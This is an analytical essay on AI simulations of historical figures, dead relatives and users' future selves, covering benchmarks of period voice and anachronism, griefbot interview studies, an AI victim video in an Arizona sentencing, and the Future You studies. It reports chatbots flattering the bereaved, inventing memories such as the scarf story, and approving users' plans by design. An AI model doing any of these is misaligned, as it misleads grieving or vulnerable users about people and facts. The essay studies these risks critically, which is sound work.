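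People of the same period disagreed with each other, so each question comes with a description of who is answering. One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and it must be answered as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu argued that Indians had taken the lead, and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. A British commission of 1882 gave Macaulay the credit, an answer that also fits the colonial period but is wrong for Basu.

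Such questions have no single right answer, so a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares a model's answer with several others, including authentic passages and deliberately flawed ones. Each answer $i$ gets a strength $s_i$ chosen to fit the results, where

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

The researchers then converted the strengths to a scale on which authentic answers average 90. They also trained two smaller models to judge style. One estimates when a passage was written, and the other distinguishes period prose written by humans from machine imitations. These are some of the results.

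| Model | Writing in a given voice (0–100) | Average dating error (years too modern) | Resemblance to human prose (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 53.8 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 | 23.7 |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 32.9 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

So GPT-6-Astra usually sounds like the right decade but rarely like a person. Underwood and colleagues read the newer models' answers and found that the models exaggerated whatever differs most from present-day norms. For example, they had characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and they made women excessively pious. The researchers give no count of these errors, and the gap between 72 and 90 includes other faults.

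A simulation could both caricature and soften the same figure, though the two faults may seem like opposites. A model could easily make a Victorian clergyman too fond of scripture and too kind about the Irish. The scores don't separate quaint attitudes from hateful ones, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens.

Readers may not notice much of this. When Underwood and colleagues compared their scores with human judgments, each ten-point difference between two models raised the chance that a reader would prefer the better one by about five percentage points above an even split. GPT-5.6 scores 45.7 points more than GPT-4o, which gives

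$$0.5 + 0.05 \times \frac{45.7}{10} \approx 0.73$$

Readers would therefore still prefer GPT-4o's answer about a quarter of the time, even though it typically sounds eighty years too modern.

The models are better at recognizing an authentic answer than at imitating one. Underwood and colleagues took low-scoring answers and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the authentic answer. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. The models had much of the necessary knowledge but failed to use it while in character.

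### What the person could not have known

*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to stop simulated figures from knowing too much. It fine-tuned a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of nine figures, including Socrates, Cleopatra and Beethoven. GPT-3.5 took each person's Wikipedia page one passage at a time, listed scenes that had probably happened, and expanded each scene into a short script with dialogue and the figure's private thoughts. Socrates got about 1,600 scenes and 896,000 words.

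The researchers also wrote fewer than a hundred "protective" scenes for each figure, in which somebody keeps asking about things outside the figure's world and the figure is baffled. When asked to write a sorting program in Python, the model trained to play Beethoven responded as if it didn't understand the question. Without the protective scenes, it answered. The model learned to act ignorant even when asked questions that were not in the scenes, although it still contained whatever it had learned about programming.

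Asking a simulated Beethoven about Python is an easy test, because almost nothing in the question belongs to his world. Keeping a simulation from using knowledge from later in the person's life is harder. The simulated Dennett mixed views from different decades of his career, and a simulation of Kant in 1770 should not draw on the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which he had not yet written.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether chatbots keep to what a character would know at a given moment. It uses fictional characters, whose lives have an agreed order of events. The researchers fixed 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, at particular moments. A language model extracted scenes from the books and turned them into 10,895 interview questions, which the researchers checked. Some questions are about future events, such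 as asking a first-year Harry who his wife is. Others are about whether a character witnessed an event, or about facts the character should already know, sometimes with a false assumption built in.

For each answer, a GPT-4 judge received a note of what the character should and shouldn't know. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's answers to a sample of 600 questions that were consistent with the character's point in time.

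| Question | Prompt only | With retrieval of earlier passages | With a separate time-and-place check | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future events | 46.0 | 51.0 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Past events the character missed | 74.0 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| Past events the character saw | 90.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Other past facts | 65.5 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 79.5 |

The prompt already ruled out mentioning anything later than the character's moment, but the model still failed on 54% of questions about the future. With the check, the same model first works out where in the books the event happens and whether the character was there. If the event is still to come, the model gets a warning not to reveal it before it answers as the character. GPT-4o could clearly work out the order of events, but didn't use it while playing Harry.

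Retrieval can make a simulation less accurate. When Ahn and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo search the books without a date limit, its score on questions about future events fell from 46.5% to 33.5%. Giving a simulated philosopher a searchable copy of the philosopher's complete works risks the same problem.

The check also slightly lowered the judge's rating of how closely GPT-4o resembled the character's personality, from 6.26 to 6.02 on a seven-point scale. Ahn and colleagues think that professing ignorance leaves less room for personality, and that the judge favoured talkative answers. If users share that preference, they will find the less accurate figure more lifelike.

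Newer models do better, at least on simpler questions. *Chronologic* contains 62 questions that a model should decline because nobody at the time knew the answer. They belong to a group of 234 on which GPT-6-Astra scored 96.1%. Even if all the marks it lost were on those 62, it would have averaged about 85% on them. But these are single questions, whereas a student talking to a chatbot can keep pressing for an answer.

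### Invented memories and borrowed words

When asked about his parents, Shao and colleagues' simulated Beethoven described a harsh father who beat him for mistakes and a mother who worked as a seamstress to support him in his early years in Vienna. The researchers praised the reply for its emotion and its memories of the father. But Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

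The training method encourages this kind of error. GPT-3.5 had to expand a short biography into hundreds of thousands of words, so it made up nearly all the detail. GPT-3.5 also rated the results, and ChatGPT helped to write the interview questions, so a plausible invention could pass at every stage. The trained figures were rated above other models of their size and close to ChatGPT, but they were weak at expressing the person's values. Values may be harder to convey in made-up scenes than a biographical detail such as a harsh father.

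A user can also supply the false memory. When Zane Cooper asked the app's Fred Trump about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, it described the game. The simulated figure accepts whatever past the user offers and invents details to fit. A griefbot can do the same when it talks about family life.

No one seems to have measured how often these chatbots invent quotations, and the rate would be hard to define because every new sentence a chatbot speaks as a historical figure is, strictly speaking, an invented quotation. These sentences do the most harm when someone copies them into an essay as the person's own words. Historical Figures began each conversation with a warning that it might be inaccurate, but a student can't tell from a general warning which sentences to doubt.

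*Conversational Interaction with Historical Figures* presents a system that retrieves material from a collection of texts, which reduces the risk of fabrication. But real quotations can also mislead. Anne Frank did write about the goodness of people, but a chatbot would be wrong to present those words as her reflection on the camp.

### Whose Socrates?

Socrates left no writings. Most of what we know of him comes from Plato and Xenophon, who admired him, and from Aristophanes, who mocked him in a comedy. Plato's Socrates often leaves people confused and annoyed, while Xenophon's is more likely to offer practical advice. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, a man complains that he can't afford to feed a houseful of female relatives in wartime, and Socrates suggests that they make clothes to sell. An AI Socrates who soothes visitors and solves their problems may be a poor imitation of Plato's character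 but a passable one of Xenophon's.

A general-purpose model blends all these sources with centuries of commentary and presents the mixture as one man, though a builder could choose one source and say so. In Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*, the historian Ekaterina Babintseva objects to this blending, criticizing a single "uncanny AI voice" that replaces many people's experiences and understandings. The problem is worse for Cleopatra, another of Shao and colleagues' nine figures, because Romans who had reason to dislike her wrote much of what survives about her.

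Micah Miner, who directs instructional technology for a school district near Chicago, told Education Week (2023) that bots could also reflect the biases of their creators. A simulated James Madison, for example, might give radically different answers depending on the programmer's politics.

Even a prolific writer's surviving texts may not show how they talked to people. In 1985 Steve Jobs hoped that a computer could capture the worldview of the "next Aristotle" during their lifetime, so that a student could one day question them. Only fragments survive of the dialogues that the first Aristotle wrote for the public, whose style Cicero admired. His surviving work is mostly closer to lecture notes, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still give a poor idea of how he spoke to strangers.

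### Models that stop in 1913

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, argue that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. Their solution is Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on texts from before a cut-off date. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a similar model for Polish, the Ranke models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a similar model for classical Chinese.

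Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested how well such cut-offs hold. They showed models descriptions of 2,344 historical events and measured how surprising each was, in bits per byte of text:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

For the period models, surprise begins to rise around the cut-off and stays higher afterwards. For a modern Llama model it stays fairly flat.

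They also asked the models to explain events and give their dates. The better-informed chat version of their own model, TypewriterLM, got only 6.2% of events before 1914 fully right (about 36 of 576) and 0.1% of later ones (one of 1,168). Under more lenient grading, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. Very little knowledge of later events leaked into its answers, but its poor performance on earlier events limits how much later knowledge those answers could reveal. The researchers traced one leak, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running publication that the library had catalogued under its first year.

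Talkie-1930, a larger model described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), contains much more information about its period, but also some details of later events, namely the Second World War and the division of Germany.

A model with a 1913 cut-off can also fail to sound like someone from 1790. Its training texts cover railways and Darwin, so it can mention both when it plays Kant. Training a model only on texts from Kant's lifetime would solve this, but most of the text in Luo and colleagues' collection, which starts in 1700, is from the nineteenth century.

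The collection also reflects whose words survive. Nearly 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Parliamentary debates supply 0.36%, and trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and pickpockets spoke, supply 0.07%. Göttlich and colleagues acknowledge that such models inherit the gaps in what archives kept and what libraries later scanned. A period model can therefore avoid modern opinions and still reflect almost nothing of what most people thought.

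To make Talkie conversational without using modern chat transcripts, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they trained it to favour replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that Claude's feedback shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After this process, an earlier version spoke in the kind of lists found on websites.

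Levine and colleagues do not report measuring flattery, so it is unknown whether it came back with the lists. It may have, because in Yang and colleagues' experiments the soothing manner of modern assistants mostly appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which is also how Talkie learned from Claude's conversation. But some of Talkie's politeness could be authentic, since Victorian etiquette writers often warned readers against contradicting people in company.

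Luo and colleagues were stricter, training their model on answers that contained only words from a particular period text, plus common words such as "the" and "thou". A few of the training conversations came from parliamentary debates of the 1850s and 1860s, in which people often contradict each other. Even so, modern models wrote the questions for the small training set and helped select the answers in both sets. A selection of old sentences can still reflect modern taste, and the researchers warn that later social values may have leaked in unnoticed.

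Training a model on period text isn't yet the best way to create a convincing historical figure. Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 at writing in a given voice, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. Talkie's base model did come first when Underwood and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to authentic answers, but they tested only open models this way. This makes it more promising for studying how people once wrote. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the first believable historical chatbots will come from models that reflect on the difference between past and present. The improvement Ahn and colleagues got from a separate check supports this view. But such a model can give a fitting answer without showing what people in 1913 expected to happen next, which is what Göttlich and colleagues want to study.

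### Teachers and historians

SchoolAI says the teachers it consulted love simulated historical figures because they engage students and connect past events to students' lives. The teachers found the figures "mostly accurate" but sometimes wanted more detail and direct citations. SchoolAI adds that teachers can watch the conversations and explain that the chatbot is playing a role. But these teachers are SchoolAI's customers, and the company gives no numbers. Pam Amendola, an English teacher in Georgia who spoke to Education Week, liked the idea in theory but did not trust such tools to give students facts.

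A busy teacher would also find it hard to judge whether a chatbot is "mostly accurate", given that experts on Dennett picked out his real answers only about half the time. SchoolAI and its critics offer opinions about learning, but neither reports comparing students who questioned an Anne Frank chatbot with students who read the diary.

Some historians object to more than the chatbots' mistakes. Schönemann called the Anne Frank chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and said that it "violates every premise of Holocaust-education". Better instructions might answer the complaint about education, but a more lifelike Anne Frank would make the grave-robbing complaint worse. Zane Cooper objected to using Historical Figures in classrooms "in any form", mainly because of its false remorse and invented events, which a better system could reduce.

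The historian Benjamin Breen sees more promise in other uses. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he expects models trained on texts from a particular period to become valuable when researchers combine them to simulate debates or legal cases. Their users would then be scholars who know the sources, a safer audience than students first learning about Anne Frank from a chatbot.

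A museum can also offer a chatbot that doesn't impersonate anyone. The Anne Frank House released a chatbot with Facebook several years before SchoolAI's. According to The Forward's *Anne Frank House, Facebook Partner On Chat-Bot With Teenage Diarist*, it was meant to provide information about Anne Frank's life and about visiting the museum. A chatbot can do both without speaking as her. If it talks about her in the third person, it can say who murdered her family, quote the line about goodness and add that she wrote it before her arrest.

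## What happens when the simulated person is someone the user has lost?

Strangers can check a simulated Anne Frank against her diary, but hardly anyone outside the family could check a griefbot of somebody's grandmother. The person who uses a griefbot is also often the one who made it. It can therefore be wrong in ways that please its user without anybody noticing.

### Letters, recordings and the mourner's own account

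Some people help to build their own simulation before they die. In other cases, Buben (2025) explains in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, someone builds it afterwards from what the person left behind. Startups use emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Annoni and colleagues quote one company, Eternos, as saying that a person's "essence lives on in perpetuity".

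Many mourners use an ordinary chatbot. For *Remember You*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked with a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. Half of them had lost a grandparent. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, sometimes alongside another program. They described the person to the software in their own words. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had fallen in love, and a man listed his friend's favourite phrases. Some also used old recordings to imitate the person's voice.

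A griefbot doesn't have to compose anything. The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil has described in the magazine Aeon a "Fredbot" that answers questions only with sentences her grandfather Fred wrote. A program of this kind compares the question $q$ with every sentence $s$ in the corpus $C$ and returns the best match:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in C}\ \text{match}(q, s)$$

A program that only returns what the dead person wrote can still mislead. A grandson might ask, "Are you proud of me?" and receive "I have never been prouder", which his grandfather wrote to somebody else. But the grandson can look up the letter and see who it was for. If the grandfather never wrote about pride, the program has nothing suitable to return, and the grandson may notice that the reply doesn't fit. A generative model can produce a proud reply whether or not the grandfather ever felt that way, and the grandson has no letter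 to check.

### Who decides what sounds like Grandma?

Li and Lan's interviewees chose what to tell the chatbot. One woman, S17, described her grandmother's warm memories, illnesses and youthful regrets but left out private matters, citing a saying that family shame should not be spread. Leaving them out was considerate, but it also gave the model a more agreeable version of her grandmother to imitate.

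Users corrected the chatbot as well. When S8's simulated father sounded wrong, she told him, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Corrections like this should improve fidelity if the user remembers the person accurately, but S8 also said that she was gradually forgetting her father's stern and stubborn side because she didn't want him to be like that. Her corrections may have moved the chatbot towards her father or towards the father she preferred, and we can't tell which from the interview.

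Mild choices can add up to a large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a father was stern in 40% of the conversations his daughter remembers and warm in the rest. She describes all the warm conversations but only a quarter of the stern ones. Later she objects to some stern replies, which halves the odds of another. The odds of a stern reply against a warm one are then

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.083$$

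The simulated father is stern in about 8% of replies. The daughter has not lied, and the model has not added any flattery of its own.

In practice, the model may well add some flattery. Most of these chatbots are built on ordinary assistants, which tend to become more agreeable when given a good deal of information about the user, as a griefbot is.

Annoni and colleagues think that, ideally, the person being copied would recognise the copy's answers as something they could have said. Singer could check his chatbot this way, but the dead can't check theirs. Usually the mourner judges the griefbot, having also written its description and hoping for comfort from it. A sibling who remembers the same father differently would be a useful second judge, but many people use griefbots privately, partly because they don't want to burden others with their grief.

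### The right tone and the wrong facts

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how mourners judge a chatbot's likeness to someone they have lost. At the University of Colorado Boulder, the researchers recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50, who each described a dead relative or friend in a short survey and again at the start of a video call. A researcher then gave this description to GPT-4, relayed messages between the participant and the model by hand, and lightly edited the replies. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

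Each participant had two conversations of about 20 minutes, in varying order. The chatbot spoke as the dead person in one conversation and referred to them in the third person in the other. Several participants addressed even the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa", although that design would seem safer.

Most participants felt closer to the first-person version, which spoke as the one they had lost. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Others liked some distance. A woman who had lost her mother found the first-person version "almost too real". Another thought the third-person narrator was more like her grandmother, who often spoke in monologues.

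The researchers conclude that participants cared more about "affective accuracy" than factual accuracy. One man's simulated stepfather got his background right but used a greeting the real stepfather would never have used. "It was like, okay, that's not him anymore," the man said. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026), a July article in Science News, reports that a small study found emotional fit mattered more than perfect accuracy. This is almost certainly the Colorado study, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence, and the Fudan study is separate.

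The result seems to have surprised the researchers, who had expected people to find the chatbots creepy, according to Metzger (2026), in *Artificial resurrection*. But it rests on what people said after a single session. Manning and colleagues didn't vary accuracy and tone separately, and participants often asked about things they had never known, so they couldn't have noticed wrong answers to those questions. Someone who forgives an error during the session might feel differently a year later on learning that a treasured story was false. The paper stresses how much the particular relationship matters, but it is inconsistent about whom two participants had lost. It lists one woman's relative as her grandmother and elsewhere calls the same relative her mother and her sister.

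The study offers some evidence that kind words don't always please mourners. Endearments such as "champ" and "sweetie" spoiled the illusion when the dead person would not have used them. But well-chosen warm words can seem insightful. One simulated family friend asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", and the participant wondered how the chatbot had come up with that. The question would suit almost anybody, and it compliments the participant by assuming that they look after everyone else. Similarly, some of DigiDan's answers may have passed as Dennett's because they were too general to be wrong.

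Neither the Colorado nor the Fudan researchers measured sycophancy. They didn't count compliments, compare the griefbots with the plain assistant or check whether the chatbots would tell users when they had behaved badly. The measurements of sycophancy come from ordinary assistants and invented characters. It is reasonable to infer from those results, and from the way people build griefbots, that griefbots flatter the bereaved.

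### The scarf

S17 showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but "you wrapped it all around my neck instead". S17 had no memory of this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in a November 2026 paper that such moments can lead to "mnemonic distortion", in which a chatbot's misrepresentations of someone become part of how we remember them. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes the paper at length.

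A griefbot's true and invented statements arrive in the same voice and on the same screen. Ward compares this to a biography of an author the reader knows well. Much of it is familiar and correct, so the reader also believes the new parts, some of which the biographer invented. Ward adds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models and to trust something that responds to them more than something static, and that grief can impair judgement. Users who want only a feeling of closeness can still be misled, because a chatbot, unlike a photograph, makes new claims about the person.

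Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without a chatbot. People forget and fill the gaps with guesses. Talking to a griefbot may even help preserve memories. Another woman in the Fudan study, S13, said the conversations had deepened her vague memories of her grandmother. However, Li and Lan point out that the chatbot keeps returning to whatever the user told it, which could strengthen those memories at the expense of the rest. A user who described the person warmly would then remember them more warmly, even if the chatbot invented nothing.

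Family stories are a harder test for Ward, because relatives also exaggerate and invent. Writing in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*, Pii Telakivi suggests treating conversational AI as a "quasi-social" partner in shared remembering, which would make a griefbot somewhat like an uncle telling family stories. But the uncle speaks as himself about something he saw or heard from someone, and his sister can correct him. The simulated grandmother claims to remember the day at first hand, and no person vouches for that claim. SmarterArticles says that S17 had no way of finding out whether the scarf was real, which is probably too strong, since she could have asked another relative or looked at the photograph again. If it showed her grandmother in a scarf, the chatbot may have made up a story to explain it.

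Chatbots can affect memory in other settings. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions, five of them misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. The number had not fallen a week later. But the study used misleading questions about a stranger's crime, while a granddaughter has years of real memories to compare with a detail a chatbot invents about her grandparent, such as a scarf.

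The scarf exchange doesn't clearly show mnemonic distortion. The invention has to enter the user's memory, and S17 noticed that something was odd. Li and Lan didn't record what anyone remembered before using a griefbot, so they couldn't measure a change. Nobody has shown the whole process happening in a mourner, though people whose memories changed without their noticing couldn't report it. Ward also says that the risk depends on a griefbot's design. The Fredbot would be a good example of a safer one, since it can't invent details such as a windy day.

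Most of the people Li and Lan interviewed said that their griefbots brought relief. Li and Lan recruited them from online groups about digital mourning and required at least a month's use, which probably excluded many people who had tried a griefbot and hated it. The relief could also be real but come from something false. One participant, S5, had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and she called the simulated grandmother to talk about it. She said, "It felt like she was forgiving me. I know it is not real."

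S5's grandmother might well have forgiven her, so the chatbot's forgiveness isn't necessarily flattery. But a chatbot that would forgive almost any user provides almost no evidence about what her grandmother would have done. S5 seems to have understood this and felt better anyway.

### Can a chatbot take a dead person's place?

Buben, a philosopher at Leiden University, worries that a chatbot could replace the dead person instead of helping us recollect them. For Buben, recollection keeps us aware of what we have lost, while replacement covers the loss by giving the person's role to something else. He compares replacement to dating very soon after a spouse's death, which many people find distasteful because it seems to undervalue the spouse. Patrick Stokes, who shares the worry, argues along Kantian lines that using the dead merely to serve our own purposes wrongs them. Accepting a substitute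 also suggests that we loved whoever filled the role and not the particular person.

Nora Freya Lindemann doubts that mourners will replace the dead with chatbots, because a mourner would hardly forget that their mother had died. Buben replies that someone can know exactly what a chatbot is and still use it to replace the person they lost.

Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler agree that replacement would be bad, partly because grief gives people a chance to rebuild their lives and their sense of who they are. But they don't think it is an urgent problem, because users know that the chatbot has no life to share and treat the conversation as make-believe, much as people have always imagined talking to the dead.

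The Fudan interviews give some support to both sides. S5 knew that the forgiveness wasn't real. S16 showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of his village and told him about his life, and described this as "a continuation of the relationship, as if the deceased were still alive". His description sounds like make-believe because of the "as if", but also like replacement because he calls it a continuation. Perhaps it was both, which is possible on Buben's account.

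Buben concludes that replacement is a danger to take seriously, though he doesn't say that every griefbot leads to it. His case is strongest when the role is to approve of the user, as with his example of someone "who would have been proud of my accomplishments". A grandfather's pride means something partly because he could have withheld it, so a chatbot that is always proud doesn't really fill his role. The case is weaker when a griefbot offers simple company on a bad evening. It is hard to see how that disrespects a grandmother who would have been glad to provide it.

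### Whose forgiveness did the judge hear?

Sometimes a living person writes everything the simulated person says. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in Arizona. At Horcasitas's sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke to the court. According to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales wrote the script herself, so a language model's sycophancy can't explain anything the likeness said.

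In a passage quoted by News-Press NOW, the simulated victim told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It also said the two men could have been friends in another life. The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and spoke of the victim's "obvious forgiveness". He then sentenced Horcasitas to the maximum of ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had asked for.

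Wales tried to be faithful to her brother. In October 2026 she told an audience at Harvard that she had left out anything she wasn't sure he would say, and had kept her own anger out of it. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports her saying that she had stopped short of making him forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know if he would have. In the video he says he believes in forgiveness, which is different from forgiving Horcasitas. But that distinction was lost once the words came from her brother's face. Her own lawyer called the video "a message of forgiveness" in WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*, and the judge understood it the same way.

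The video flattered Pelkey by showing him at his most generous. It may also have been a good likeness, since nearly 50 letters from family and friends echoed its message, according to CBS News. It served Wales, who wanted the maximum sentence and told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge. She also said that making it had helped her heal. The video presented the judge with a victim who was easy to admire. Its kind words to Horcasitas may have contributed to his long sentence by making the loss seem greater. Pelkey might have approved, or he might have asked for leniency. At the Harvard event, the classicist Kathleen Coleman objected to writing words for the dead, however sure the writer is, because "nobody is ever completely predictable".

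In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The court accepted the real footage in the video but found the AI likeness unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as the victim's own (Brown, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, 2026). The state and the family had argued that the video clearly credited Wales (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026), but the court decided that disclosure didn't solve the problem. The participants in Colorado who said "grandma" to a third-person narrator also knew they were talking to an AI.

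Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the script herself at the new hearing. The judge would then hear the same words, but as a sister's account of what her brother believed.

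## Does a simulated future self tell users what they want to hear?

Christopher Pelkey's relatives could compare the script with the man they had known, but no one can check a simulated future self this way, because nobody has met the sixty-year-old that a student of twenty-five will become. The chatbot has only the student's own answers to work from, and most of what students can say about themselves at sixty is what they hope for.

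### How Future You makes a sixty-year-old

The best-known system of this kind is Future You, from researchers at MIT and elsewhere. Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) say in *Future You* that they built it to strengthen "future self-continuity", how connected people feel to the person they will be decades from now. Earlier research linked this feeling to saving more money, doing better in school and having better mental health.

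The user starts by filling in a questionnaire about who matters most to them, a low point, a turning point and something they are proud of. They also describe the career, finances, family and daily life they would like at sixty. An image-editing model then adds wrinkles and white hair to the user's photograph.

Next, the software inserts the answers into a template. The template introduces the user as a sixty-year-old who is "successful" in the profession they named and can "give definitive advice and life lessons". GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version, expands each answer into a "future memory". In the researchers' example, someone who hopes to teach biology in Boston gets a memory of helping a struggling student pass the class and seeing the student's face light up.

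The user then exchanges messages with the future self, whose profile picture is the aged portrait. The future self writes first, following instructions the user doesn't see. It has to mention casually that the future might turn out differently, explain what became of its dream and tell "the happiest stories about your family". After that, the user can ask it anything.

### What did the studies measure?

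In the 2024 study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One used Future You for 10 to 30 minutes, another chatted with an ordinary assistant, a third filled in the life questionnaire without meeting a future self, and a fourth answered only the psychological questions. The table shows the average changes on seven-point scales.

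| Group | People | Anxiety | All negative emotion | Feeling unmotivated | Future self-continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future You | 73 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.77 | +0.42 |
| Ordinary assistant | 103 | −0.12 | −0.38 | −0.58 | +0.06 |
| Life questionnaire only | 76 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.14 | +0.22 |
| Psychological questions only | 92 | +0.21 | +0.07 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

Anxiety fell significantly more with Future You than in the two groups without a chatbot, but the difference from the ordinary assistant just missed significance (p = 0.059). The researchers report no significant difference between the two chatbots in overall negative emotion or feeling unmotivated, so part of the relief may come from chatting with any friendly assistant. Future You clearly beat all three alternatives only on continuity with the future self. The anxiety result also has an unresolved discrepancy, because the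 degrees of freedom in the published test fit 380 people, not 344.

The researchers asked how realistic the future self seemed, but a realistic figure can still be wrong. They didn't measure its accuracy or whether it ever disagreed with anyone. Self-esteem rose by 0.10 both with the future self and with an ordinary assistant. This is mildly reassuring about flattery, because a chatbot that mainly flattered people might be expected to raise their self-esteem more. But one short session may be too little to change how people see themselves.

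A second paper called *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) compared three versions built on Claude 4. One used text, one spoke in a clone of the user's voice, and one added a moving, aged face. Each version had 23 users, and a control group of 23 talked with a neutral-voiced chatbot that did not represent them. After adjusting for starting scores, continuity was 0.60 points higher than in the control group with text, 0.76 higher with voice and 0.74 higher with the moving face. The three versions did not differ significantly.

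None of the three versions reduced anxiety significantly more than the neutral chatbot did. With only 23 people per group, this doesn't refute the earlier result, but the reduction in anxiety is less well established than the sense of connection.

Albrecht and colleagues asked about trust, engagement, realism and persuasiveness, but again not about accuracy or disagreement. People who found the simulated future self more persuasive gained more continuity with their future selves ($r = 0.39$). This correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation ($0.39^2 \approx 0.15$), and the causation could run either way, since people who felt close to their future selves by the end may have rated the chatbot more generously.

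The researchers also compared Claude 4 with three other models, using five simulated participants and GPT-4 as the judge. Claude 4 scored much higher than the others on emotional effects, connection to the future self, trust, persuasion and realism. A model could score very well on all of these by warmly endorsing a user's bad plan.

### Encouragement and approval

The future self's good fortune is deliberate. MIT News' *AI simulation gives people a glimpse of their potential future self* reports the researchers' concern that the realism could backfire if a simulation took a negative turn, so the system warns users that it shows only one possible future.

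Some optimism may well make the simulated future self more accurate, too. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people overestimate how long a setback will make them miserable. Someone terrified of failing an exam may learn something true from an older self who failed one and recovered. But the same research found that people also overestimate how long an achievement will make them happy. A future self who is still overjoyed with pride in a career thirty years on would reinforce that mistake.

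It matters whether the future self is encouraging the person or approving the plan. One participant in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study was choosing between medical school and full-time currency trading. A future self who took up trading could say, "I lost most of my savings in the first two years. I was all right in the end, but I wouldn't do it again." The participant would hear that they can survive a disaster, which is encouraging, but also hear a clear objection to the plan. If the future self instead said, "Trading gave me the freedom I always wanted," it would be approving the plan without helping the participant face a disaster.

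Future You's template makes the second kind of answer much more likely. It includes a low point, but one from the user's past that the sixty-year-old got through long ago. It also makes the career a success before the conversation starts. When this future self approves of the user's plan, it is following its instructions. Its approval is therefore poor evidence that the underlying model is sycophantic, though the user hears approval whether or not it is.

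That approval also carries no information about whether the plan will work. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after meeting a happy future self is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{happy}) = \frac{P(\text{happy} \mid \text{success})\,P(\text{success})}{P(\text{happy})}$$

If the software produces a happy future self for every plan, good or bad, then $P(\text{happy} \mid \text{success})$ and $P(\text{happy})$ are both 1, so $P(\text{success} \mid \text{happy})$ equals $P(\text{success})$, the chance the student started with. The student could still learn something from the details, such as what traders do all day, if the model gets them right.

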